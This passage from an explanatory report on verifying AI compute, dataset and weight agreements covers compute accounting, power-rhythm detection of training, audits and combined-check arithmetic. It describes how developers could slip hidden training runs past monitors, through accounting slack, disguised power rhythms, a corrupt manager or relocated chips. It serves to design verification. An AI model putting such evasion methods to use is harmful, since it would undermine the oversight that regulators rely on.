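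Even that is too lenient, because training on 8-bit numbers would double the chips' peak speed and could cut the share to 4%. The developer could also declare a permitted run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations and secretly train the same model for another 2 × 10²⁵, which takes only 1.6% of capacity. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against such combinations of declared and undeclared work, for instance by halving the thresholds. If the regulator capped declared runs at 5 × 10²⁵, the hidden part would have to be at least another 5 × 10²⁵, or 4% of capacity.

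The margin also shrinks as the fleet grows. Dean and Larsen argued that extra auditing could hold the accounting error to about 6%, which would be just good enough for this fleet if the developer hid a whole run. It would be far too loose for a bigger one:

| Fleet | Share of a year's capacity that a 10²⁶ run needs | Time the whole fleet needs | Forbidden runs that a 6% error could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
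| 100,000 H100s | 7.9% | 29 days | 0.8 |
| 100,000 B200s, each equal to about 2.25 H100s | 3.5% | 13 days | 1.7 |
| 1 million H100s | 0.8% | 3 days | 7.6 |

Most of the error arises because the verifier doesn't know how efficiently the developer uses its chips. In the simplest version of compute accounting that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier works out how many chip-hours the declared jobs should have taken at the best efficiency it thinks possible. Suppose it assumes 40% of peak speed, but the developer's engineers have quietly reached 44%. The declared jobs then take only 91% of the year, and in the remaining time the fleet can do 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, so the developer could hide a forbidden run.

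The verifier could assume 50% to be safe. But then an honest developer that reaches 40% can't account for a fifth of its chip-hours and looks guilty. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such a developer become more efficient, though this would mean handing over valuable know-how.

Measuring the electricity helps less than one might hope, because the same energy can pay for very different amounts of arithmetic. Multiplying by zeros, for instance, takes about half as much energy as multiplying by awkward numbers. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these differences on Nvidia's A100, an older chip, and calculated the most hidden work that a perfect power meter could miss. They express it as a share of peak capacity, and a forbidden run is about 3% of this fleet's peak. If H100s behave like A100s, the results are:

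| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work the meter could miss, as a share of peak | Equivalent in forbidden runs |
|---|---|---|
| The meter reading and the number format of the declared jobs | 116% | 36 |
| Also the energy the declared jobs need, from re-running them | 34% | 11 |
| Also that hidden work needs as much energy as two tested pieces of a language model | 7.1% | 2.2 |
| Also that no chip was cold and idle | 5.9% | 1.8 |
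| Also the exact power used for everything except computing | 3.0% | 0.9 |

The first figure exceeds 100% because the hidden work could use a faster number format than the declared work. The figures are worst cases, and real cheating would probably hide less. In a test, though, a cheating run hid work worth 41% of peak capacity while drawing the same energy as an honest one. The hidden work was 8-bit integer arithmetic, which Kimpson and colleagues don't consider a viable way to train a frontier model. However, every row after the first requires the verifier to know the chips' clock speed, which nobody has a deployable way to measure.

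Re-running randomly chosen jobs scales much better. If the developer covers the forbidden run with invented jobs, about 8% of the reported chip time is false, and fewer than 40 random checks give a 95% chance of finding some of it. With a million chips, the verifier would need fewer than 400 checks. Re-running doesn't catch a real job that the developer has stretched to cover a hidden one, so the regulator needs both methods.

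The timing of the power draw can also reveal training. Chips in a training run calculate for a moment, then exchange results, and this cycle makes a data centre's power rise and fall about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, five minutes of readings were enough for it to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs. It would be useful in the forty halls that supposedly serve customers, but not in the sixty where training is normal.

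A developer can disguise the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each training step. The best version hid 73% of five-minute periods, but a small language model trained this way needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality. If that holds for large models, the hidden run would take 15% of the fleet's capacity instead of 8%, which is much harder to keep out of the accounts.

### What each method adds

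Compute accounting does not help verify the other two promises. The whole fleet could train the model on the publisher's books in 30 seconds, and a 400-gigabit cable could transfer the weights elsewhere in 16 seconds.

In the table below, a signed statement costs $100,000, which covers ten weeks of inquiries by the developer's own staff. An audit costs about $300,000 per promise, assuming it takes 27 person-weeks, as METR's work at Anthropic did.

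| Promise | Method | Would catch | Would miss | Cost a year | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Attestation | A run that a team can't keep secret | A run known only to a few loyal people | $100,000 | Somebody exposing the run |
| Compute | Audit and inspection | Missing chips, unlisted jobs, conflicting stories | A real job stretched to hide another | $300,000 | Logs the developer can't rewrite |
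| Compute | Technical verification | Invented jobs, training in the wrong halls | Work small enough to fit in the accounting error | $18 million to re-run 1% of jobs, plus meters | A correct chip count and guarded meters |
| Dataset | Attestation | Use that a lawsuit or employee reveals | Use that leaves no record | $100,000 | A right to search the data |
| Dataset | Audit and inspection | Copied passages, purchase records | Files left out of the archive | $300,000 | A hash filed before training |
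| Dataset | Technical verification | Undeclared data in the steps it repeats | Paraphrased books, later training elsewhere | Up to $200 million in slower training | A check of the starting weights |
| Weights | Attestation | A copy that later turns up | A copy that nobody uses | $100,000 | A lineage test or an informant |
| Weights | Audit and inspection | Unexplained access to the weights | Copies made before the auditors came | $300,000 | Complete access records |
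| Weights | Technical verification | Large transfers over monitored cables | A drive in somebody's pocket | Cheap taps, expensive guards | Searches at the exits |

The $200 million figure assumes that training in the sixty halls takes 19% longer, as in Liu and Sharma's largest test. At that price, most contracts with publishers would probably rely only on a hash, a search of the data and a penalty.

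Baker and colleagues suggest another check, in which the developer has to show where a random sample of the training data came from. If another model wrote some of the text, the developer would have to produce the program that generated it, which might expose paraphrased books. But the books make up only 0.005% of a run on 10 trillion tokens, so a sample of 1,000 passages would have about a 5% chance of including any text from them.

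Scher and Thiergart also favour keeping the weights inside one closely watched data centre. Baker and colleagues add that the developer could encrypt every copy so that only monitored chips can read it. They doubt that interviews or power sensors would work here, because running a stolen model on a small scale takes few people and few chips.

### Four checks and one corrupt manager

If several checks are independent and check i exposes a breach with probability pᵢ, the chance that at least one succeeds is

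1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

where Π means multiplying the terms together. Suppose that the forbidden run has a 20% chance of exposure by a whistleblower, 40% by interviews and an audit of records, 50% by compute accounting with re-run jobs, and 60% by the power rhythm. (All four figures are invented.) Together they give

1 − 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 90%

No single check does better than 60%, yet a cheater would escape all four only one time in ten.

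Suppose that one manager keeps the job logs, maintains the power meters and chooses which employees the auditors meet. If she helps the developer cheat, three of the checks fail and only the whistleblower is left. The chance of detection falls from 90% to 20%, and the penalty needed to deter the run rises from slightly more than the developer's gain to five times that gain.

Even if there is a 50% chance that the manager is corrupt, the relevant figure is still 20%, not the 55% average of the two cases, because a developer cheating covertly would approach her first and start the run only if she agreed. The developer does take a risk by asking, since she might report the request.

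Technical checks can also fail together. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as largely independent, but network taps and power sensors both rely on a small trusted cluster to analyse the results, so a flaw in that cluster could defeat both.

Repeating the same check also adds less than the formula suggests. If every five-minute period gave an independent 27% chance of noticing the best-hidden training, the software that follows the power rhythm would catch practically every run within a day. In the simulations it caught 87%, because some runs had a rhythm that the trick hid well, and these stayed hidden all day.

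The regulator can reduce these risks by ensuring that nobody at the developer controls more than one check. For example, the meters can send their readings straight to the regulator, and auditors can pick interviewees from the payroll. Defeating technical checks also takes rare skills. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A verifier could contact most of the leading researchers and ask whether anybody had tried to hire them to defeat such checks.

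### When most alarms are innocent

Adding checks also adds false alarms. Suppose that an inspectorate runs the same four checks once a year on 1,000 data centres, ten of which are cheating, and that each check wrongly flags 2% of honest sites. The chance that an honest site sets off at least one alarm is

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%

The inspectorate would catch nine of the ten cheaters, but it would also flag about 77 honest sites. Roughly 90% of the flagged sites would be honest.

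The inspectorate could choose to act only when two checks agree. That would cut the number of innocent sites flagged to about two, but it would catch only six of the ten cheaters. A better approach is to treat one alarm as a reason to ask questions. If a separate follow-up check flagged 80% of the cheaters and 2% of the innocent sites, the inspectorate would be left with about seven cheaters and one or two innocent sites.

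The follow-up has to be a different kind of test. Kimpson and colleagues list innocent activities that could have the same rhythm as training, including bulk tests of a model and servers that only process customers' prompts. Those would set off the alarm every week, so repeating the measurement would only make an honest developer look worse. The verifier could keep a list of known innocent rhythms for each site, but a cheating developer that knew the list could adjust its training to match one.

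### From a query to a finding

Baker and colleagues set out a series of increasingly intrusive responses to ambiguous evidence. If the power rhythm in one of the forty customer halls looked like training, the regulator could proceed as follows:

1. **Query.** It asks what the hall was doing and compares the answer with the job log. Most innocent cases should end here.
2. **Focused investigation.** It re-runs many more jobs from that hall and counts the chips, leaving the other 99 halls alone.
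3. **Fuller access.** It interviews the hall's technicians separately. The developer's own engineers, who already know its secrets, then check whether the declarations are true. If doubts remain, the regulator's experts read the code themselves.
4. **Pause.** If the suspected breach is serious and may still be going on, the developer switches off the hall. This costs about $48,000 a day in lost chip time, compared with $4.8 million for the whole fleet.
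5. **Finding.** The regulator records a technical fault, a breach or an unexplained event.

As with mismatched hashes, both sides need to agree beforehand on the deadlines and limits of each step. They also need a rule for unexplained events, because a cheater could otherwise break the agreement in many small ways, each with a plausible excuse. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties. For example, the agreement could allow three unexplained events a year and penalize each one after that.

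### Three different provers

For a solvent domestic company within reach of a court, signed statements and audits should provide most of the enforcement. The regulator can also add hashes and power meters fairly cheaply, and use the electricity grid to look for undeclared chips.

Parshall considers a developer that splits a 10²⁶ run into groups of 16 chips and hides each group behind another business's electricity meter. Each group would use about as much power as 20 American homes. To finish within two years, the developer would need about 130 such sites, and roughly 235,000 American sites use enough power to hide one. Inspectors would need to visit fewer than 3,000 of these a year, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one group within the two years, provided they recognised the chips. This is manageable, as the US workplace safety agency does about 30,000 inspections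 a year.

A foreign reseller may be beyond a court's reach, so its signature is worth little without a deposit. If diverting a shipment would earn it $20 million and the checks have an 80% chance of catching it, the deposit has to exceed $25 million. With a 20% chance, it has to exceed $100 million, which few honest resellers could afford. Location pings, signed reports from randomly chosen chips and small first shipments are therefore worth spending money on, because they raise the detection rate. If the reseller also rents out computing, the agreement could require it to report customers' violations. Baker and colleagues suggest that a failure to report could count as a sign of complicity.

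When a rival state makes the promise, legal penalties hardly matter and whistleblowers face much greater danger. Technical checks that both sides can trust therefore become worth their high cost, as do inspectors to guard them. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, the United States and China would also each keep their own means of verification, and the treaty's central body is expected to rely mainly on member states for intelligence.

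*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that no single tool would defeat a determined state, but that a combination could expose secret training. It recommends coordinating inspections across sites. Some training methods can continue after losing a group of chips, so a state could otherwise switch off each site just before inspectors arrived and continue training at the others.

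The accounting margin matters least in this case. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites with the power of 10,000 H100s, each of which could do 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. Reducing the accounting error at declared sites from 6% to 3% would not help find them.
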